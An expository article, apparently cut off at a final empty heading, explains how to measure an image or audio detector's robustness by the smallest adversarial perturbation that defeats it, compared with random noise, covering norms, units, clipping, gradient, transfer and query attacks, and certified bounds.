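# Measuring a detector's robustness by the size of the perturbation that defeats it: adversarial perturbations compared with random noise

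## What the size of a defeating perturbation measures

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input belongs to a class of interest, such as copyrighted music, spam or malware. It takes the input as a list of numbers, such as the samples of a recording or the pixel values of an image, and returns a yes or a no. Evasion means altering an input that belongs to the class until the detector returns a no. Researchers test detectors the same way, by changing an input until the detector fails and recording the size of the change. They often compare this size with the amount of random noise needed to make the same detector fail, which is usually much larger.

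Someone who runs a detector has a practical reason to measure both how much random noise defeats it and how small an adversarial perturbation can. A detector that fails under a little random noise will have problems in everyday use, even without an adversary. One that withstands heavy noise but fails under a small, deliberately computed perturbation may work well for years, until someone with a motive computes that perturbation.

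### The perturbation and its size

Write x for the original input and x + δ for the altered one. The perturbation δ is the difference between them, sample by sample or pixel by pixel. The number of values in one input is its dimension, d; a 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. Since δ is itself a list of d numbers, it has no single size until somebody picks a rule for turning the list into one number. Three such rules matter for comparisons with noise:

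- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between x and x + δ.
- The RMS size is the ℓ2 norm divided by √d, and gives the typical change per value.

The perturbation δ = (0.01, 0.03, 0.03, −0.09) changes an input of four values. Its ℓ∞ norm is 0.09, the largest absolute change. The squares of the changes are 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0081. They add up to 0.01, so the ℓ2 norm is √0.01 = 0.10. Dividing that by √4 = 2 gives an RMS size of 0.05.

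A second perturbation lowers each of the four values by 0.05. It has the same ℓ2 norm (0.10) and RMS size (0.05) as the first, but its ℓ∞ norm is smaller, at 0.05.

A test usually caps the size of the perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, explains that under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, no pixel may change by more than ε. This limit is called the perturbation budget.

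### Distance to the decision boundary

Every possible input is a point in a d-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the inputs for which the detector outputs yes from those for which it outputs no. For a classifier with many classes, *Not So Robust After All* (2023) defines the boundary as the inputs on which two or more classes tie for the highest probability. A perturbation defeats the detector when it moves the input across this boundary. The minimum adversarial perturbation is the smallest that does so, measured in a stated norm, and its size is the distance from the input to the boundary.

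Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, write this down for a classifier that computes a score f(x) and answers according to its sign:

Δ(x) = min ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x) · f(x + δ) ≤ 0

The product is negative when the two scores have opposite signs. A score of exactly zero counts as a changed answer. The word "adversarial" refers to the minimum, as in the phrase "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014).

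Fawzi and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. The images are two pixels by two, so d = 4, and each shows either a vertical or a horizontal line. Line pixels start at 1 and background pixels at 0. A small amount a is then added to every pixel in a vertical-line image and subtracted from every pixel in a horizontal-line image. With a = 0.05, the pixels of a vertical-line image add up to 2.2 and those of a horizontal-line image to 1.8. A detector can therefore identify vertical-line images without using the direction of the line. It halves the sum of the pixels and subtracts 1, which gives +0.1 for every vertical-line image and −0.1 for every horizontal-line image, so it classifies all of them correctly.

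This detector gives a vertical line a score of 0.10, and the two perturbations above lower that score by different amounts. Lowering every pixel by 0.05 reduces the sum by 0.2 and brings the score to exactly 0, which no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.10 can do. The uneven perturbation has the same ℓ2 norm, but its four values add up to −0.02, so it lowers the score only to 0.09. A change in that direction must be ten times larger, with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0, to defeat the detector.

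Another detector for the same images multiplies pairs of pixels and so responds to the orientation of the line. It makes no mistakes either, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two detectors. Its distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of a. The brightness detector has a distance smaller by a factor of seven because it relies on a cue that a trivial change removes. Fawzi and colleagues take the distance as a measure of how strong a concept the classifier has learned.

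People read a larger distance as greater robustness because no perturbation smaller than that distance changes the detector's answer, whatever its direction and whether it is adversarial or random. At a distance of 0.71, this includes every perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and many larger ones.

A detector that flags every input is perfectly robust but useless, so perturbation sizes are only meaningful when comparing detectors of similar accuracy. The size a test reports is also rarely the true minimum. For most detectors, nobody can compute that minimum exactly, so the test reports the smallest defeating perturbation its search found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state formally that the measured size is an upper bound on the true minimum. A large measured size may therefore mean that the detector is robust or that the search was weak.

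Each distance also describes only one input, and a detector has to handle many. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) distinguishes radius-based measures, which find the smallest defeating distance from each input, from error-rate-based measures, which fix the allowed perturbation size (the budget) and count the failures. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as a single-number summary. The robustness-perturbation curve keeps more of the information by plotting the share of inputs still classified correctly against the budget. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve because two models' curves can cross, in which case which model looks better depends on the budget.

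### White-box and transfer attacks

How close a search comes to the true minimum depends a good deal on what the searcher knows. In a white-box attack, the searcher knows everything about the detector, including its gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each input value. For the brightness detector it is 0.5 at every pixel, so the best attack is to lower all the pixels equally. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, so the search has to proceed in steps and may cross the boundary somewhere other than the nearest point.

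Operators of commercial detectors rarely publish them, but an outsider can still mount a transfer attack by building or borrowing a substitute model, computing a perturbation on it, and trying the result on the real detector. Such attacks can work because, as Carlini and colleagues note, a perturbation that defeats one model will often defeat another with a different architecture and different training data. However, the search measures the distance to the substitute's boundary, which differs from the real detector's. A transfer attack that succeeds at size 0.1 proves only that the distance to the real detector's boundary is at most 0.1, and it could easily be far less.

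Testers who can choose therefore prefer the white-box figure. Carlini and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A detector that resists a white-box adversary also resists one with less knowledge, but the reverse does not follow.

### Why set noise beside it

Suppose testing finds an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.1 that defeats a detector. The detector could be fragile to any disturbance of that size, or only to disturbances in a few of many directions, as the brightness detector is. The perturbation's size alone can't distinguish these cases, but a comparison with random noise of the same size can, because the noise's direction isn't chosen to defeat the detector. If the noise defeats the detector about as often, choosing the direction gave the attacker little or no advantage. If the noise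 has to be ten times larger, the original perturbation succeeded mostly because of its direction.

Adding noise also requires no knowledge of the detector, because there is no gradient to compute and no substitute model to train. Microphones, cheap cameras and bad connections even add it unintentionally. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise uses random changes as an attack for someone with no access to a model's architecture, parameters or gradients. Those changes are random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, however, so the word "random" alone does not specify how the input was changed.

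Many detectors come with a claim that they resist noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) quotes one such claim from a music recognition service and reports a test with random noise, run partly to check it. A noise test checks such a claim directly, while an adversarial test measures resistance to perturbations designed to defeat the detector, which the seller may never have promised.

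Testing with random noise cannot replace an adversarial search, even with millions of samples. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. An adversary searching for the failure may find it within hours. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding one, so a tester would almost certainly see the same results as from a system that never fails.

Fawzi and colleagues measured both quantities on the same classifiers, which were trained to tell handwritten fours from fives. Every image was scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1. The classifiers were support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary in their linear form and a curved one in their polynomial forms. For the adversarial figure, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer. For the noise figure, they drew 500 random perturbations of equal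 ℓ2 norm around each image and looked for the largest norm at which no more than 1% of them changed the answer. Both columns give averages over the training images, and each ratio is one average divided by the other.

| Classifier | Test error | Adversarial size (ℓ2) | Noise size (ℓ2) | Noise ÷ adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | about 12 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 | about 11 |
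| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | about 10 |

The noise figures are startlingly large. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the *other* digit is 0.72, so even the linear classifier keeps its answer under noise that moves the image further than the nearest real example of the wrong class. With the cubic classifier the noise has two and a half times the norm of the picture underneath. And yet a chosen perturbation of 0.24 is enough to change the answer. The more flexible classifiers gain on both measures at once, so the ratio hardly moves while the adversarial distance triples. Someone who looked only at the ratio would miss the improvement. (For linear classifiers there is a proof that the gap grows with the square root of the dimension.)

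### Where the comparison came from

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. Its networks are tiny by present standards and its numbers are now of historical interest, but the design is still in use. *CCAR* (2026), for instance, tests its networks against both Gaussian noise and gradient-based attacks.

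Szegedy and colleagues searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could only approximate the minimum, and they reported the result as an RMS size. Perturbations with an average RMS size of about 0.0065 made the image classifier AlexNet label a random selection of photographs "ostrich".

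One comparison with noise used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Adversarial perturbations with an average RMS size of about 0.06 brought a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The two sizes can't be compared directly as thresholds for failure, because the adversarial perturbations caused errors on all of the images and the noise on only about half. Noise was very unlikely to bring accuracy to 0%, since a network guessing among ten digits is still right about one time in ten.

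Another experiment in the paper compares random noise with adversarial perturbations of the same size that were computed against a different network. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and computed perturbations of the test images against one of the networks. At an RMS size of 0.062, these perturbations defeated that network every time. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of the altered images, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. When the perturbations were scaled up to an RMS size of 0.1, the error rates of those two networks rose to 98% and 43%. Gaussian noise of that size produced error rates of 2.8% and 2.7%, compared with 2.1% for both networks on the clean images.

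## Choosing the norm and the unit

The norm determines which perturbation is smallest. Lowering every pixel by 0.05 defeats the brightness detector described above, and so does lowering one line pixel by 0.20, because the detector's output depends only on the sum of the changes. The even change is a quarter the size of the single-pixel change in the ℓ∞ norm (0.05 against 0.20) and half the size in the ℓ2 norm (0.10 against 0.20).

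Two other norms give different answers. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and it comes to 0.2 for both perturbations. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change at all, so by that measure the single-pixel change is the smaller one, 1 against 4. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 isn't a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves it the same.)

### What each norm allows

An ℓ∞ budget of ε applies to each value separately. An attacker can change every value by ε at once, and leaving one unchanged doesn't allow the others to change more. An ℓ2 budget applies to the input as a whole. As *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, some values can barely change while others change much more. In a 3,072-value image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by 0.5, which is half its full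 range, or every value by about 0.009.

For a linear detector, the best attack has a simple form under each norm. Under ℓ∞, it changes every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Under ℓ2, it changes each value in proportion to its gradient. Under ℓ1, it can put the whole perturbation on the value with the largest gradient, because spreading it over other values never achieves more.

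Neural networks show a similar pattern. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) computed perturbations against the image classifier VGG-19 for several ℓp norms. An ℓp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the pth root; ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. The perturbations tended to spread over all the pixels for large p and to concentrate on a few as p approached 1.

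The norm should reflect the changes that a tester expects or fears. Carlini and colleagues suggest considering ℓ0 when the features are binary, since a value that can only be 0 or 1 can't change by 0.03. For random noise, Franceschi and colleagues associate ℓ1 with sparse noise, such as isolated black and white pixels, and ℓ∞ with the dense errors from rounding a signal.

They also note that the ℓ2 norm conveniently stays the same under an orthonormal change of basis, such as a rotation of the axes that describe the input. Rotating the perturbation (0.10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.071, 0.071). Its ℓ2 norm is still 0.10, but its ℓ∞ norm has fallen from 0.10 to 0.071. An ℓ∞ figure therefore depends on the coordinates in which it is measured.

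A detector that does well under one norm may do badly under another. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that, in general, no single decision boundary is the most robust in every norm. In its example, a classifier that learns the best boundary for ℓ∞ is still vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

### Converting between ℓ∞ and ℓ2

Let m be the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation. One of the squared changes is m² and none is negative, so their sum is at least m². There are d of them and none exceeds m², so their sum is at most dm². Taking square roots gives

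‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

*On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (2023) states that for any q > p ≥ 1, a perturbation's ℓp norm is at least its ℓq norm and at most d^(1/p − 1/q) times as large, where d is the number of values in the input. The two norms are equal when the perturbation changes exactly one value, and their ratio is largest when it changes every value by the same magnitude. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the largest ratio is d.

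A common ℓ∞ budget for images is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation within this budget can reach about 1.74. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and √150,528 is about 388, so the ℓ2 norm can reach about 12.2. For either image, a perturbation that uses the full budget can have an ℓ2 norm as low as 0.031 if it changes only one value.

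The range is too wide for a guarantee in one norm to replace a guarantee in another. Suppose a tester has proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.5 defeats a detector of 3,072-value images. The inequality then guarantees resistance to ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.5/√3072, about 2.3 steps out of 255. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) addresses this problem in extending guarantees for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ to the norms between them. The standard inequalities give no meaningful bounds because they depend on the dimension, so the paper derives better bounds from geometry.

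Linear detectors are an exception. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, show that changing the norm multiplies the distance from every input to a flat boundary by the same factor, which depends on the detector's weights. For the brightness detector, the ℓ2 distance is always twice the ℓ∞ distance. With a curved boundary, the factor can vary from input to input. Göpfert et al. give an example in which a set of points all lie at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola but at different ℓ∞ distances, so the points that share one ℓ2 budget for a successful attack need different ℓ∞ budgets.

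Two perturbations can even swap places when the norm changes. Take an input of four values, and compare a change of 0.06 to all of them with a change of 0.10 to just one:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06) | 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (0.10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The even perturbation is smaller by ℓ∞ and larger by every other measure. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) shows that changing s values by a each gives an ℓp norm of a · s^(1/p). When s is in the thousands, the choice of p can reverse a comparison with noise.

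Suppose an attacker defeats an image detector by changing nine of 3,072 values by 25/255 each, while random noise has to move every value up or down by 10/255. The noise is more than seven times as large as the attack by ℓ2 (2.17 against 0.29) but less than half as large by ℓ∞ (0.039 against 0.098). A reader who saw only the ℓ∞ ratio would conclude that the attacker gained nothing by choosing the perturbation's direction.

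A search that minimises ℓ2 doesn't also minimise ℓ∞, so the ℓ∞ norm of its result is a poor estimate of the true ℓ∞ minimum. A tester who wants figures in both norms should run a separate search for each. A claim about a defence should likewise be tested in the norm it specifies. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5. An attack with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 may be worth publishing, but it doesn't refute the claim, because on a 3,072-value image its ℓ2 norm could be as high as 5.5.

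### Range, normalisation and clipping

Two reports can use the same norm but different units. Software may store the same pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 255. A change of 8/255 on the first scale is 16/255 on the second and 8 on the third, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms grow by the same factors. If a report gives "ε = 0.03" without the scale, it could mean nearly eight steps out of 255 on the first scale or nearly four on the second. The noise-to-adversarial ratio is the same on every scale, provided both sizes are measured on the same one.

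The ℓ2 norm also grows with the dimension d when the RMS size stays the same. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for handwritten digits had an average RMS size of about 0.06, which is an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 over 784 pixels. In an image with 150,528 values, the same RMS size gives an ℓ2 norm of about 23. Comparisons between inputs of different sizes should therefore use RMS sizes, or at least give d so that readers can convert.

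Many networks take standardised inputs, meaning the software subtracts the dataset's mean from each value and divides the result by the dataset's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a raw change of 8/255 becomes about 0.125 after standardisation. When colour channels have different standard deviations, as they often do, no single factor converts an ℓ2 norm between raw and standardised values. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of image classifiers for financial data, handles this well by stating every budget in raw pixel values from 0 to 1 and converting it when the model takes standardised inputs.

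Normalising each input separately changes what a reported distance means. Fawzi and colleagues scaled every digit image to an ℓ2 norm of 1, so their distances are fractions of each image's original norm. If a bright image has a raw norm of 20 and a dim one a raw norm of 5, a reported distance of 0.1 is a raw change of 2 in the bright image and 0.5 in the dim one. Relative sizes can be useful, and decibel figures for audio work in a similar way, but a tester needs to know each input's norm to compare them with raw sizes.

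A perturbed pixel may end up below 0 or above 1, and software usually clips it to the nearest allowed value. Clipping is easy to overlook, but Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, point out that it shrinks the perturbation whenever it changes a value. For example, adding 0.10 to each of two pixels with values 0.98 and 0.50 should give a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.141, but the first pixel can rise only to 1.00, so the actual norm is 0.102. To reach the intended norm, the tester has to scale the perturbation by 1.4, adding 0.14 to each pixel, which changes them by 0.02 and 0.14 after clipping. Their algorithm finds this scaling factor exactly, whereas earlier software approximated it by repeated trial.

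Clipping usually affects the noise much more than the attack, because the noise is larger. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to an image whose pixels are all either black (0) or white (1). About half the draws push a pixel out of range, so clipping cancels them, and it limits the rest to a change of 1. The RMS size of the noise after clipping is about 0.51. If an adversarial perturbation of RMS size 0.06 defeats the same detector, the ratio of noise size to adversarial size is about 17 using the nominal noise level and about 8.5 using the noise left after clipping. Raising the nominal level further would add little, since the RMS size after clipping levels off near 0.71 on such an image.

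Saving an image in an 8-bit file rounds each pixel value to a whole step. A change of less than half a step disappears, so a tester who saves the perturbed images should reload them and measure the perturbations again.

### Budgets in image benchmarks

Researchers who test image classifiers mostly use a handful of conventional budgets. The two main collections are CIFAR-10, which consists of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which consists of larger photographs. Scionis and colleagues list the reference budgets for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

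| Images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

The ℓ2 budget for ImageNet is six times the one for CIFAR-10, but it is slightly smaller per value because ImageNet images have many more values. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, the ImageNet budget of 3.0 is an RMS size of about 0.0077, compared with about 0.0090 for the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The budgets for different norms also permit very different attacks. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 produces an ℓ2 norm about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, allows a single value to change by about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

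*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for all CIFAR-10 models and the same ℓ∞ budget for all ImageNet models. The ImageNet models work at different resolutions, but the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 applies to all of them because ℓ∞ limits each value independently. A fixed ℓ2 budget would allow a smaller RMS perturbation at higher resolutions, since a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 3.0 at 224 by 224 pixels has a norm of about 4.0 at 299 by 299 if its RMS size stays the same.

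Croce and colleagues say that they took these budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. This is a sensible reason for an upper limit, but it doesn't explain the choice of 8/255, since any smaller budget would meet the same condition. Göpfert and colleagues call the choice of norm and budget "somewhat arbitrary", and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already described ℓ∞ as a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because people also notice how many pixels change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends norm limits because they make the adversary's power explicit and reproducible, but doesn't treat them as a full account of what looks similar.

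The shared budgets let people compare classifiers on the same images, but there is no special reason to use them elsewhere. A copyrighted song with audible hiss is still copyrighted, so someone testing a music detector could use a far larger budget than 8/255 suggests without changing the true label. Carlini and colleagues argue that altered malware only has to keep working, so the change may not need to be small at all.

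### What a report has to state

For another person to reproduce a perturbation size, the report has to give at least:

- the norm, and whether an ℓ2 figure is raw or RMS;
- the number of values in the input, counting colour channels, at the resolution where the tester added the perturbation;
- the value range, and whether the size refers to the input before or after normalisation, with the constants or the rule for each input;
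- the treatment of out-of-range values and rounding, and whether the tester measured the size afterwards.

The noise figure needs the same details. From "an ℓ2 norm of 0.43 over 3,072 raw pixel values between 0 and 1, measured after clipping and rounding", a reader can work out that the RMS size is about 0.0078 and that the ℓ2 norm would be 0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1.

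## Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation

Once the tester has fixed the norm, the unit and the value range, finding the minimum adversarial perturbation is an optimisation problem. For an input x that the detector flags correctly, it reads:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, such that the detector's answer on x + δ is no and every value of x + δ stays in the allowed range

The solution gives one distance for each input. A fixed-budget attack instead searches perturbations up to a chosen size ε for the one that lowers the detector's score the most. Over a set of inputs, this gives the robust accuracy, which is the share still classified correctly at that budget.

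Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack software, divide gradient-based attacks into these two families. Minimum norms carry more information, because a tester can use them to calculate the robust accuracy at any budget but can't tell from the robust accuracy at 8/255 how many of the failures would also have happened at 1/255. Nothing in a fixed-budget search favours perturbations smaller than the budget, so the norm of the perturbation it returns is a poor guide to the minimum. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple algorithms can recognise nearly all the images that a standard set of attacks produces at 8/255. Comparing an attack with noise requires a perturbation size, so it calls for a minimum-norm attack.

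### The exact answer for a linear detector

A linear detector computes f(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, and flags the input when the result is positive. A perturbation changes the score by w · δ, so it has to make w · δ equal to −f(x) or lower. Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖w‖_q is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's. Some perturbation always reaches the limit exactly, so the distance to the boundary is

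‖δ*‖ₚ = f(x) / ‖w‖_q

The ℓ2 distance is therefore the score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the ℓ∞ distance is the score divided by the sum of their absolute values. Take a detector with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and an input with a score of 0.9:

| Norm to minimise | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Best perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 0.225 | (−0.225, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 0.18 | (−0.144, −0.072, −0.072, −0.036) |
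| ℓ∞ | 9 | 0.10 | (−0.10, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10) |

Each of these perturbations lowers the score by exactly 0.9.

The formula does not account for the range of allowed values. If the first value of the input is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can fall by only 0.05, which lowers the score by 0.2. The other three values must lower the score by the remaining 0.7, which raises the ℓ∞ distance from 0.10 to 0.14.

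For a linear classifier with several classes, the tester repeats the calculation for each wrong class, using the differences between its weights and those of the correct class, and keeps the smallest distance. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) applies the ℓ2 formula to image classifiers that first estimate 312 readable concepts, such as "has curved beak", and then feed them to a linear classifier. The paper reports that a new training method raises the minimum norm, measured on the concept values, from 0.46 to over 4,200. The second figure can't be a true minimum, because each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A classifier that still tells 15 bird species apart must change its answer somewhere within that distance. The same quick check works on any reported distance.

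### Searching with gradients

A neural network has no such formula, but close to any one input its score is roughly linear, with the gradient in the role of w. Dividing the score by the gradient's dual norm therefore gives an estimate of the distance. Sridhar calls this kind of estimate a conservative lower bound, but it can be too high or too low. Suppose that changing a single value by t gives a score of 0.1 − t − 20t². The gradient at t = 0 is −1, so the estimate is 0.10, but the score reaches zero at t = 0.05.

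Gradient attacks handle the curvature by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. In projected gradient descent, the most popular, the tester fixes a budget, and whenever a step exceeds it, the software moves the perturbation back to the nearest permitted point. To find a minimum norm with a fixed-budget attack, the tester runs it at several budgets. If the attack succeeds at 8/255 and fails at 4/255, the tester tries 6/255 next and keeps halving the interval until it is narrow enough. Cinà and colleagues used a search over budgets with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and found it competitive with attacks designed for minimum norms.

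The budget can also change during a single run. Scionis and colleagues' version of APGD starts from the linear estimate of the distance, shrinks the budget after each success and expands it otherwise, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

These searches can fail for reasons that have little to do with the detector's robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute such failures particularly to using a fixed step size and to maximizing cross-entropy, a standard training loss. When a network assigns its predicted class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the search without a direction to follow. Dividing all the network's class scores by a constant can restore the gradient without changing any of the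 network's decisions.

The choice of attack can greatly change a test result. One classifier in the study correctly classified 93.52% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 89.48%. APGD with a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the class scores, aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

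### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

The norm of the perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimum norm. Accuracy measured under the attack is likewise an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might defeat the detector on some of the inputs where the attack failed.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to tighten this bound without tuning by the user. It combines two versions of APGD with different losses, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as defeated if any of the four succeeds. They tested it on 49 deterministic classifiers from published work on defences, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's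 figure was within 0.03 points of the result from an attack that needs much more computation. RobustBench, the public ranking described above, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

The choice of software library can also affect how small a perturbation an attack finds. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks together, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, and the version in a library called ART scored 26%. ART's version started from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying the smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2%, while another library that used a different loss by default scored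 95.9%.

They also ran a simple check that any tester can copy, which is to remove the limit on the perturbation's size. An attack could then replace the image with one of another class, so it should succeed every time. One library's implementation of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, which suggests a problem with the attack rather than the classifier.

A certified lower bound comes from a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the detector's answer. One way to prove this is to find a number L such that moving the input by any distance r changes the score f(x) by at most L · r. No perturbation smaller than f(x)/L can then bring the score to zero. For a linear detector, L is the dual norm of the weights and the bound is exact. For a network, multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid L, but it is often far too large, because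 the product is accurate only if every layer amplifies the same change as much as possible. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that certificates often underestimate robustness badly, especially for models trained without certification in mind.

When the two bounds are close, they nearly determine the robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 93.96%, and the classifier's developers had proved a lower bound of 93.32%, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The developers' own attack had left 96.38%, so most of the earlier gap between the bounds came from a weak attack.

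A wide gap between the smallest successful attack and the certified lower bound makes the noise-to-adversarial ratio uncertain too. Suppose noise defeats a detector at an ℓ2 norm of 1.0, the best attack found succeeds at 0.10, and a certificate guarantees that no perturbation below 0.02 will. The ratio is then between 10 and 50. Without the certificate, the tester knows only that it is at least 10.

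### Attacks with less information

A transfer attack follows a substitute's gradient, which generally points in a somewhat different direction from the real detector's. If both detectors are linear and their weight vectors are at an angle θ to each other, a perturbation along the substitute's direction needs an ℓ2 norm 1/cos θ times the minimum to defeat the real detector. It has to be twice as large at 60 degrees and ten times as large at about 84 degrees. This fits the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues described earlier, in which perturbations computed on one network defeated another much more often once they were scaled up.

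An attacker limited to queries can submit altered inputs and see the scores, or perhaps only the yes or no, but has no gradient. For a 3,072-value image, one gradient gives the effect of a small change to every value at once. A query gives the effect of one particular change, so an attacker with a few thousand queries has to settle for a less efficient direction and usually a larger perturbation. In fixed-budget tests, this shows up as inputs that survive the query attack but not the gradient attack. The figures below, from Croce and Hein, give the accuracy left by Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image, and by the best single gradient-based attack in AutoAttack:

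| Images and budget | Unaltered | Best gradient attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.24% | 80.92% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 79.28% | 32.34% | 20.44% |

Each row is a different classifier. Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks in the last two rows, and at least as well as all of them on the nine MNIST classifiers in the study. White-box knowledge can't make the true minimum larger, but it doesn't help much if the gradients are misleading. A white-box tester can also run query attacks, and should keep the smallest perturbation found.

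Some detectors have no useful gradients, for example because they first round their input to a few levels. RobustBench excludes such models, along with those that behave randomly or run their own optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues explain that these features often stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust. A tester who can't exclude such a detector has to design an attack specifically for it.

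### From minimum norms to a curve

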